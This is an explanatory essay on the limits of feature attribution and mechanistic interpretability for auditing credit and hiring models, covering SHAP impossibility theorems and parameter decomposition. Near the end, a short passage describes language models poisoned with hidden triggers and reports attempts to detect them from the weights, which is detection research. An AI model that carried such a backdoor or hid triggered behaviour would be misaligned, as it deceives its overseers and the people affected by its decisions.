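A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the model and tosses a fair coin scores 0.5 on both, and the two numbers add up to 1 for any other kind of guessing as well. The theorem states that for every complete and linear attribution method, and every rule:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

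It assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the small range the user is asking about, and a single training example can be enough. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that follow either description within the range and straight lines outside it. Large enough networks of neurons like the toy scorer's meet the second condition, but a class of only linear models doesn't.

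The proof constructs two models that the user can't tell apart. Each model adds together a separate function of each feature. Linearity and completeness together make a feature's attribution equal to its function's value at the applicant minus that function's average over the baseline. In the first model, the function rises near the applicant, and its slope outside that range is chosen so that the attribution is exactly zero. The second model is built the same way, but its function falls near the applicant. The user sees zero for both models, so the rule switches with the same probability, q, for both. Specificity can then be at most 1 − q and sensitivity at most q. The models f(x) = x and f(x) = 2 − x are a simple example.

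This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions mislead users about any particular lender's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves, ax^n − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve, they prove that the sign of the attribution can differ from the sign of the true slope more than a quarter of the time.

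They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of them tables (wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, proteins and abalone) and three collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and picked 20 test examples. To measure each feature's actual effect, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict which direction of change would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

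SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a method that averages gradients over nearby inputs did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The experiments on direction are less convincing than the theorem, because they treat a large positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature will raise the output. This fails even for f(x) = x with a baseline of 1, where an applicant at 0 gets −1 and an applicant at 2 gets +1, although raising the feature would raise the output for both. A careful user would also consider which side of the baseline the applicant is on. Integrated Gradients probably did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline because no applicant is then below it. But the theorem covers careful users too, because it allows any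 rule for interpreting the attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Suppose the question is whether a feature affects the output at all within a range δ, and the output can't change faster than L per unit. After n random queries, a test that looks for changes larger than ε gives no false alarms and detects a real effect with probability:

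1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features may act together, to an estimated 20,000 for ten features. A computer can handle that many, and the queries require only black-box access. For the question about the input, an auditor who can query the model freely may learn more than one who receives a table of SHAP values.

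### When retraining reverses the ranking

Lenders also use attributions to rank features by their importance across all decisions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) examines how such a ranking changes when a developer retrains the model with a different random seed. Its example is a credit model that uses annual income and the debt-to-income ratio. The two features are strongly correlated, so a model can rely mainly on either and predict about equally well. Over 20 training runs, SHAP can rank income as the main driver about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half.

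They prove that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can have all three of the following properties:

- It is faithful to the trained model.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when the developer retrains.
- It is complete, which here means that it puts every pair of features in order.

The proof that no ranking of inputs can always be faithful, stable and complete takes four lines. Suppose one trained model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Only a tie avoids the contradiction, and a ranking with a tie isn't complete. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a computer proof checker.

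The problem seems to be common, since they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. For gradient boosting, a popular method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, they derive an idealised formula for how much the dominant feature is overweighted, 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. At a correlation of 0.8, one feature would appear about 2.8 times as important as the other. They recommend training at least 25 models and averaging the attributions, which brings reversals below 1% but means reporting some features as tied.

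Averaging over 25 models may not tell an applicant why one particular model refused the loan. The average describes that refusal only if the lender uses all 25 to decide. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. Their result matters more for general claims, such as an auditor's finding that a lender's model depends on a proxy for race. The auditor can't learn from one set of weights whether such a finding would hold after retraining, though a screening test for tree-based models can flag suspicious pairs of features. Finding out for certain requires the training data and code.

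### Disagreement about what counts as faithful

Researchers have proposed many ways to measure which explanation is most faithful, but these measures don't always settle such disputes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight measures and shows that three of the best known can each rank a different explanation of the same decision highest.

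In their example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three candidate explanations assign different importance to the features, and each one picks out the two it rates highest. The criteria are:

- Infidelity, the average squared error when one uses the attributions to predict how the score changes. Lower is better.
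- Sufficiency, the fall in the score when only the two chosen features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness, the fall in the score when the two chosen features are removed. Higher is better.

| Attributions to features 1–4 | Two chosen features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
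| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion (in bold). Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the criteria is simply wrong. A list of two features could mean that the decision depends on them or that they would be enough to produce it. Someone has to decide which meaning is intended before anyone can test whether the explanation is true.

They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The procedure groups related features into factors, computes Shapley values against the profile of an approved applicant, and selects the factors with the largest values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

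The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A notice that lists two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem, but it could leave out factors that led to a penalty. If an applicant has two faults and either is enough to trigger the same penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a general rule for such cases, but they conclude that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender didn't approve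 the application. In the toy example, the choice of reference applicant could determine whether the notice puts income or missed payments first.

### Language models as explainers

Few loan applicants could make much use of a table of Shapley values, so several groups have proposed having a language model turn the numbers into sentences. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on loans that two conventional credit models had scored. When the prompt included a ranking of the 24 features, the language models copied it with only one error in 3,000 outputs, a feature name with "months" in place of "years".

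The results were very different when the prompt contained only the applicant's data, the predicted risk and the outcome of the loan. On average, between 6% and 23% of the four main reasons matched the reference ranking, compared with 17% for features picked at random. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the best result to 52% for logistic regression and 38% for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

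These are no longer the best language models, but a stronger one would face much the same difficulty, because the prompt contains almost nothing about how the credit model works. The language model has to rely on what usually matters in lending, so it may produce a sensible account of credit risk that has little to do with why the credit model refused the loan.

Supplying the attributions doesn't guarantee an accurate written explanation either. Pratama and Tseng gave a small model, Microsoft's phi-2, the four main drivers of a prediction and their directions. In one case they audited, it described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. One case with a weak model shows only that the failure can happen. Pratama and Tseng reasonably conclude that a lender should check the text after the model writes it, and checking the direction of each factor is easy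 to automate.

A language model can also make the prediction itself. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) had three small open models estimate whether borrowers would repay, and asked them whether each feature helps or hurts. They compared the answers with SHAP values in detail for two features, and most agreed. The clear exception was Gemma 2 9B, which described a high debt-to-income ratio as harmful, while its SHAP values were positive at higher ratios. The researchers looked at a trend across many borrowers, which is better evidence of direction than a single attribution, but they estimated it from 250 loans, with only four switching orders for each.

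There is also evidence in favour of models' own explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation helped other models predict what it would do. This held for every model in the study, and for the best ones the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is a much better test than asking people which explanations they prefer, which shows only that the explanations are plausible. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), for example, underwriters and consumers preferred the explanations of a language model fine-tuned for mortgage approval to those of an untuned one, on qualities such as clarity and trust.

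Even a true reason can be of little use. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain refusals under fixed rules, such as those for US public housing. In one case, a family had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone barred them. Gemma 4 12B correctly cited the assets. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, they would be refused again because of the home.

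In 37% of the explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, no change to the cited facts would reverse the decision. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct was almost useless for finding these explanations, but a strong language model could find them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

The most capable models did much better. For refusals with several reasons, 92 to 99% of their explanations cited facts that could reverse the decision if changed, although many models still struggled when there were four or more independent reasons. Unlike the models in the study by Geng and colleagues, these had the complete rules in their prompts. To do the same for a neural network, someone would first have to work out its rules.

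### Replies, and models that need no separate explanation

Defenders of attribution can fairly object that critics judge it by the wrong question. If f(x) = x and an applicant's score is average, zero is the correct attribution for its difference from the average, because there is no difference. People often ask for such comparisons, as Miller's work on contrastive questions suggests. On this view, the mistake is to treat an attribution as advice about what to change. That seems right, so anyone who reports an attribution should also report the baseline and what readers can't infer from the numbers.

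For some simple models, attribution is also exact. In logistic regression, the inputs multiplied by their weights, plus the intercept, add up exactly to the log-odds, as Geng and colleagues note. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that for any linear model, every attribution method that meets a short list of conditions, including completeness and linearity, gives each feature its gradient times its value. Bilodeau and colleagues exclude linear models from their theorem and say that all the methods recover how such a model behaves. This isn't quite true when an applicant's value for a feature equals the baseline average, because SHAP then gives that feature zero whatever its slope. In that case one can read the weight directly.

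This suggests using only models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that are interpretable by construction, partly because post-hoc explanations fail in the ways described here. A lender using such a model can take the reasons for a refusal from the same terms that produced the score, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful.

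The usual objection is that readable models predict less well. In Geng and colleagues' study of 39,239 consumer loans, logistic regression, the readable model, scored 0.27 and XGBoost 0.38 on a measure of how well a model identifies defaulters, where guessing would score about 0.14. A lender that gave up this much accuracy would refuse more people who would have repaid, or lend to more who wouldn't.

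But logistic regression is about the simplest readable model. Caruana and colleagues' additive model for pneumonia patients, which has a separate curve for each feature, lost no accuracy. The credit studies didn't test that kind of model, so they don't show how much accuracy a lender would have to give up.

Extra complexity can also bring a statistically significant gain that makes little practical difference. Pratama and Tseng combined five models, including a neural network, and ranked borrowers by risk better by a statistically significant margin. At the cut-off they used, the combination caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a tuned random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. It cut the cost of errors by less than 2%. A random forest isn't readable either, but the comparison shows why a lender that defends an opaque model should have to state the benefit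 in loans and defaults.

Rudin's proposal looks strong for decisions based on a few dozen well-defined inputs, and the lender should probably have to show that a readable model would do worse. The proposal is much harder to follow when the input is a chest X-ray or the free text of a résumé. A single pixel or word means little on its own, so a curve showing its effect would explain little, and Bilodeau and colleagues found no attribution method that worked well on images. Anyone who wants to know how a network reached a decision from such inputs has to look inside it.

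## Reading the mechanism out of the weights

Researchers who study a network's internals usually want a mechanistic explanation, an account of the steps by which the network computes its output. Their work makes the strongest case that a network's reasons can be recovered from its weights. If people can translate the weights into steps they can follow, an auditor doesn't need the training data to learn how the network reaches its decisions, and Lillicrap and Kording were too pessimistic about compact descriptions.

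### Networks that researchers have read in full

Researchers have read the mechanism out of the weights of a few small networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 study of modular arithmetic by Neel Nanda and colleagues. Modular addition works like a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Without being programmed to do so, the network had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles using the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. It then gave its highest output to the number whose angle matched the total.

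A more recent case involves Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the weights of a network that plays the game, along with the network's architecture and the game's source code. The models could analyse the weights with Python but could not run the network.

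Within about six minutes, the two models had each translated the network's weights into an ordinary program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In the network, two neurons register the ball's direction, four calculate where it will come down, and the next layer steers the paddle to that spot. The bricks have no effect on the move. The models could also write matching programs without being told that the weights came from a game.

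This is a complete reading from the weights alone, but the network is unusual because Astra had written the weights itself, following a plan, without any training. Only 4% of the weights are nonzero, and their typical size is 10. In a network trained to play the same game, nearly all the weights are nonzero, with a typical size of 0.08. The result shows that weights can be enough to recover the mechanism when they encode a tidy program. A trained credit scorer is probably more like the trained game network.

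### Why single weights are hard to read

A reader can learn very little from a single weight in a trained network. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to change a network's weights without changing any of its outputs. In the toy credit scorer, every applicant would get the same score if one swapped neurons A and B, or doubled both of neuron A's input weights while halving its output weight from 0.6 to 0.3.

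Neurons aren't reliable units either. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and a single computation may involve many neurons. Researchers often respond by studying activations, the values that neurons pass on while the network runs. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite these values as a mixture of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. A transcoder imitates a whole layer in a similar way, so that researchers can follow features from one layer to the next. Barez and colleagues report that researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights by mid-2024.

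Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder has a different design from the layer it replaces, and may get the same results by different steps. They also point to feature splitting, in which these methods tend to break a broad feature into several narrow ones when researchers allow more features. In the extreme, a transcoder could have a separate feature for every training example, which would amount to memorising the data.

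### How parameter decomposition works

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. The weights between two layers form a matrix, which is a table with one row for each receiving neuron and one column for each value that comes in. The method writes this matrix, W, as a sum of parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a list of numbers, and uvᵀ is the table of every number in u multiplied by every number in v. Mathematicians call such a table rank-one. The part takes a weighted sum of the incoming values, with the numbers in v as the weights, and adds the result to the receiving neurons in the proportions set by u. Researchers say the part "reads" along v and "writes" along u.

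In the toy scorer, the matrix has the rows (1.0, −0.5) for neuron A and (−0.5, 1.5) for neuron B. One can split it by neuron, with one row in each part, or by input, with one column in each part. Both pairs add up to W exactly, and so do infinitely many others. Bushnaq and colleagues use four demands to choose among them, and they train the parts by gradient descent to meet these demands:

| Demand | How training enforces it |
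|---|---|
| The parts add up to the weights | A remainder holds whatever the parts leave out, and a penalty keeps it small |
| Each input needs few parts | A penalty grows with the number of parts needed |
| Removing unneeded parts, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged | Training removes such parts, some at random and some so as to do the most damage, and penalises any change in the output |
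| Each part is simple | Each part has only one u and one v, and parts that many inputs need carry an extra penalty |

The toy scorer shows how the second demand works. An applicant needs a part if removing it, wholly or partly, would change the score.

| Applicant | Neuron A | Neuron B | Parts needed, split by neuron | Parts needed, split by input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, none missed | 3.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
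| $50,000, one missed | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $30,000, two missed | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

For the first two applicants, neuron B's sum is negative, so the neuron outputs zero with or without its part. The split by neuron needs fewer parts across the three applicants, so it would rank higher. If no applicant had missed a payment, the two splits would tie.

The third demand requires the method to count two parts as needed even if they cancel each other out. If one part adds 2 to the sum at the output and another subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that a looser rule would let an analyst invent a separate part for every past applicant, tuned to give that applicant's score, and declare all the other parts unneeded. This decomposition would reproduce every past decision but would only be a lookup table. Under the stricter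 rule, the other applicants' parts must be harmless even when they are switched on, and invented parts generally wouldn't be.

In practice, a second network looks at the activations and estimates how much an input needs each part, as a number g from 0 to 1. Training then runs the model with altered weights:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + m₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part's m can take any value from its g to 1. A part with g = 1 therefore stays in full, while a part with g = 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. The output should barely change whichever values m takes.

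Nobody can test every combination, because even 100 unneeded parts can be kept or dropped in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and random tests can miss the harmful combinations. Suppose 50 of these parts each raise the sum at the output by 0.1 and the other 50 each lower it by 0.1. Dropping a random half typically shifts the sum by about 0.5, but dropping exactly the 50 that lower it shifts the sum by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also search for harmful combinations, using gradients to move the values of m in the direction that increases the error. They call this version adversarial parameter decomposition.

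### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They had trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They decomposed its 24 main weight matrices but left out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. The decomposition had about 10,000 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

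They then checked whether the parts behave like the model. The original model had a loss of 2.71 on new text, and all the parts together had 2.72. When they kept only the needed parts, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. This difference is larger than it looks, because language models improve slowly late in training. The original model had reached these losses after 8 to 12% of its training.

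Many parts have a recognisable role. Several of these are in the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. One is active on the word "it", another on conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but", and a third on newlines. To test this more systematically, Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick the odd one out from a set of texts, all but one of which need a given part. The model did about as well as it did with transcoder features, as long as the researchers left out texts that barely need the part.

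The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. Across an eightfold range in the number of available parts, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features they were allowed. This is good evidence that the number of parts in use reflects something about the model and not just a setting the analyst chose.

### From "princess" to "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues followed one prediction through the model. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. They looked for the parts that matter for this word and traced how strongly each one influences the next. The two strongest routes run as follows:

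- At "princess", parts in the first layer respond to female names and to text about women, though one of them also responds to unrelated contexts. Attention in the last layer carries this information forward to "lost", as part of a general tendency to attend to the previous word. A part in the last layer then raises the probability of "her".
- At "lost", parts in the first and third layers respond to the verb and raise the probability of pronouns.

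Removing that last-layer part from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost", the model also predicts "his", but the parts on the corresponding route are less specific to one gender. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess sentence through the model with only the six main parts it uses for the prince sentence, and it again predicted "his". This suggests that the model uses male pronouns by default unless the text points the other way. An auditor of a hiring model would want to know about a default like that, and querying the model wouldn't show how it arises.

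The six main parts for the princess sentence are enough to produce "her", but they leave out the parts that hold back other predictions. Running the model with only those six gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. The probability falls below 0.0005 when the search for harmful combinations chooses which of the supposedly unneeded parts to keep.

A 150-part circuit does much better on the stricter test, but harmful removals still lower the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to understand the whole circuit. They suspect that a lot of earlier work on circuits has the same weakness as their six-part version, because researchers never tested for harmful removals.

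This result partly contradicts and partly supports Lillicrap and Kording's argument. The model can be divided into pieces with roles that people can name, which is more than Lillicrap and Kording thought possible in 2019. But explaining how a very small model handles one pronoun takes about 150 pieces, so the explanation is not compact.

### An edit by hand, and the limits of the method

If a part does what its description says, changing the part should change the model in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in the third layer that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They left one part's v unchanged, so that the part stayed active in the same places, and replaced its u with a direction that raises the probability of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, like ":o".

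Bushnaq and colleagues compared their manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights on examples of the desired behaviour. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the edit, with fewer side effects. Trained on only ten, it had fewer side effects than the edit on the surrounding text but more on text in general. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an easy case, since the model has a few parts devoted to emoticons. The edit is useful evidence that they correctly understood the part they edited, but it doesn't show that one could correct a lender's model this way.

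The parts also fail when researchers search for harmful removals. KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero when they match. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output had little to do with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness isn't the right goal, because a search can add up many tiny effects that would never matter in practice. They suggest testing whether the parts withstand the removals that people would actually make, but say they don't know how much robustness is enough.

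The circuits show how strongly one part of the model influences another, but not the exact rule that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a circuit alone. A separate network estimates which parts are needed for each input. Its reported dimensions imply over 400 million weights in its main layers, about six times as many as in the whole model it helps to explain. The removal tests partly check its estimates, but an auditor would still be relying on one opaque network to explain another.

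### Larger models

The models that lenders and employers use may have billions of weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested a variant of parameter decomposition on models with up to eight billion weights. They argue that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone don't show which parts the model uses. Finding out requires the activations produced when text runs through the model.

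Their method links each part to an activation feature of the kind a sparse autoencoder finds, and switches the part on when that feature is active. Training also checks the output of the matrix under study, while the earlier method relies mainly on the model's final output. In a model with dozens of layers, the final output gives only an indirect signal about a matrix near the beginning.

They compared the two methods on one weight matrix from each of three models:

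| Model | Odd one out, new | Odd one out, earlier | Overlap, new | Overlap, earlier | Editing, new | Editing, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

The first pair of scores comes from an odd-one-out test like the one above, where guessing would score 0.20. Overlap measures how often two parts are active on the same tokens, so a low number means the parts aren't redundant. The editing score measures how well removing selected parts affects one chosen feature while sparing the others, compared with removing random parts, which would score 1.

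On the two larger models, the earlier method did little or no better than guessing on the odd-one-out test, and its edits were no better than random ones. The new method did much better on both. However, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects on scores. The odd-one-out test measures whether a part makes sense to a reader, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The editing scores are better evidence because they come from changing the weights and observing the effect. But one matrix holds only a small fraction of Qwen-3-8B's eight billion weights, so nobody has yet read the whole model this way.

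Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 main matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. They studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a task that researchers had already examined closely. Earlier work had found which attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) lead the model to choose "Mary". Cao and colleagues found individual parts within those heads. Some respond to repeated names and feed a later head that shifts attention away from the repeated name. Removing one pair of parts in that later head largely stopped this effect. Knowing what to look for helped them, and they say they only partly understand several similar parts.

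### Reading weights without running the network

Another group of studies tests whether language models can tell what a network does from its weights alone, without any inputs. Interest grew from a 2026 report by MIT researchers that GPT-6 Astra could do this for small networks. When Goworek and colleagues repeated part of this work, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each correctly named the game that a network plays in all 12 attempts. With the weights shuffled, they did no better than chance, so their correct answers weren't just guesses.

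Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games they had invented. Astra identified where objects appear on the board, but it mostly missed how the games work, such as which action does what. A person could see the layout in a simple heat map of the first layer of weights.

In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave language models ten tasks in reading networks' weights and used monitoring software to prevent the models from running the networks. One task was to work out what a round of fine-tuning had taught a model from the change in its weights. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. They did much worse at repairing faulty networks, where GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.57 on the tasks it attempted and Opus scored 0.40. The Claude models also did no better than guessing at telling whether a network lacked a skill or had the skill but something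 was blocking it. These scores are lower bounds, because Marasini and colleagues gave zero to any run that their software flagged and hadn't yet reviewed those runs.

In Ahmed's test with small image classifiers, Claude Opus 5.5 often did impressive arithmetic without tools. For example, it worked out that one network had stopped after about three training updates. It inferred this from a running average that keeps 90% of its old value at each update, so about 0.73 (0.9³) of the starting value remains after three. This also shows that weights can preserve a trace of the training run.

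Claude was much less reliable about what the networks were for. One network sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as recognising animals. It correctly found a feature related to the colour green that favours one output, but it called that output "frog" when it was for trees. As with the renumbered outputs, Claude seems to have filled in the meaning from CIFAR-10.

Following about 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader, and Claude could probably have done better with a calculator. But it would have been much easier to identify the outputs by running a few satellite images through the network.

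### What inputs the methods need

Parameter decomposition needs inputs, but they need not be the original training examples. Cao and colleagues used two billion tokens of text for each decomposition, and the companies behind Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B haven't published their training data. The method doesn't need labels either, because it compares the altered network's outputs with the original network's, not with the right answers. An auditor of a credit model could use recent applications, which the lender should have even if it deleted the training set.

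The result still depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Suppose an auditor runs the toy scorer only on applicants who never missed a payment. Neuron A computes 1.0 × income − 0.5 × missed payments, but the decomposition might split this into two false parts, 1.0 × income + 7 × missed payments and −7.5 × missed payments, which add up to the true weights. For these applicants, the first part gives the correct value and the second always gives zero, so the method would mark the second as unneeded.

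This false account meets all four demands, but for the applicant who earns $30,000 and missed two payments, the part marked as needed gives neuron A a value of 17, when the true value is 2. The auditor would also wrongly conclude that neuron B does nothing, since it passes on zero for everyone who never missed a payment.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) describe this problem and a way to reduce it in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so they wanted to find only the parts that matter for a few chosen inputs. Their method also runs a second stream of ordinary inputs from the same kind of data as the model's training set. The parts have to explain the chosen inputs by themselves, and one large leftover part in each matrix handles everything else.

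The method was tested on a 12-layer language model with two very common lines of Python code. After "import numpy as", the model predicts "np", and after "import pandas as", "pd". The method found 248 parts. Removing the parts specific to either line erased that completion and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged. When the decomposition was run on the two lines alone, without the second stream, the resulting parts also reproduced both completions correctly, but removing any of them badly damaged the model's behaviour on other text. An auditor who checked only the two lines would not have noticed the difference between the two decompositions.

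Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped what the parts write. In each of two pairs, they exchanged the u of the "numpy" part with the u of the "pandas" part. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including within longer pieces of real code. This result is some of the best evidence that such parts are faithful, because training never optimised them for swapping. But they acknowledge that it's a very easy case, since each completion is a short memorised sequence.

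The same approach works for broader questions. For CSS, a language that controls how web pages look, it found 1,638 parts, using about 7% of the computation that Bushnaq and colleagues needed for the same four-layer model. A model made of only these parts handled CSS much like the original but failed on every other language. An auditor might isolate the parts that matter for applicants near a lender's cut-off, though none of these studies examined a credit or hiring model.

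Using a narrow set of inputs loses information even with the second stream. If two mechanisms are always active together on those inputs, the method may merge them into one part. For the two lines of Python, it found 77 parts in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition used at least 1,708 on the same lines.

Backup mechanisms are a more serious concern for an audit. A network may have two mechanisms that can each do the same job alone. Because the method keeps as few parts as possible, it may include one and leave the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network with two such mechanisms, and the decomposition missed many of the parts involved. They found early signs of the same problem with CSS. An auditor who removed the parts that respond to a proxy for race might therefore leave a second mechanism in place, and should query the edited network to check.

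Inputs that differ from the training data can also hide a rule completely. In the pneumonia project, an auditor who ran the neural network only on patients without asthma would have had no reason to isolate the parts that respond to asthma, even though the weights would still have contained the rule. The auditor could avoid this without the original records by including patients with each condition that the network takes as an input. This is manageable for a network with 46 inputs, although covering every combination of conditions is not.

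Reading the mechanism from the weights is much harder when someone has deliberately hidden the behaviour. A poisoned model acts normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase that few ordinary inputs would include. In the study by Goworek and colleagues, Astra read the weights of small language models as text and picked out a model poisoned during training in all 10 runs. It picked out another, poisoned by additional training afterwards, in 7 of 10. It never found the trigger or described what the trigger would make the model do.

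## Whether two auditors would read the same mechanism

Two auditors given the same weights could give a regulator different accounts of how a lender's network works. For example, an auditor could split the toy credit scorer's weights by neuron or by input, and parameter decomposition would rate the two splits equally if no applicant had missed a payment.

An explanation is identifiable when the evidence and the method's criteria allow no other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrowed the term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. They count two explanations as incompatible if both have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They don't count a difference in the level of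 detail as a conflict.

### Two circuits that pass the same test

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender's network compares two records of whether an applicant has a job, one from the employer (A) and one from the tax office (B). Each is 1 if it shows a job and 0 if it doesn't. The network flags the application when the records disagree, a function known as exclusive or (XOR). It has four neurons, each of which passes on zero if its result is negative:

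- Neuron 1: A + B
- Neuron 2: A + B − 1
- Neuron 3: A − B
- Neuron 4: B − A

The output is 0.5 × neuron 1 − neuron 2 + 0.5 × neuron 3 + 0.5 × neuron 4, and the lender flags anything above 0.25.

| Employer (A) | Tax office (B) | Full network | Neurons 1 and 2 only | Neurons 3 and 4 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

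An auditor who keeps only neurons 1 and 2 gets every decision right and would report that the network checks for at least one record of a job, then rules out applicants with two. An auditor who keeps only neurons 3 and 4 also gets every decision right, but would report that the network checks separately for a job missing from each record. Both circuits pass a standard test because each reproduces the network's decisions when run alone.

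Méloux and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. It was small enough to list every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR.

A single neuron can have several readings, because the auditor has to decide which of its values count as "yes". Neuron 1 in the example outputs 0, 1 or 2. A cutoff of 0.5 makes "yes" mean "at least one record shows a job", while a cutoff of 1.5 makes it mean "both records show a job". A reading is valid only if the meanings given to earlier neurons account for what later ones do. Even so, the 85 circuits had an average of about 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

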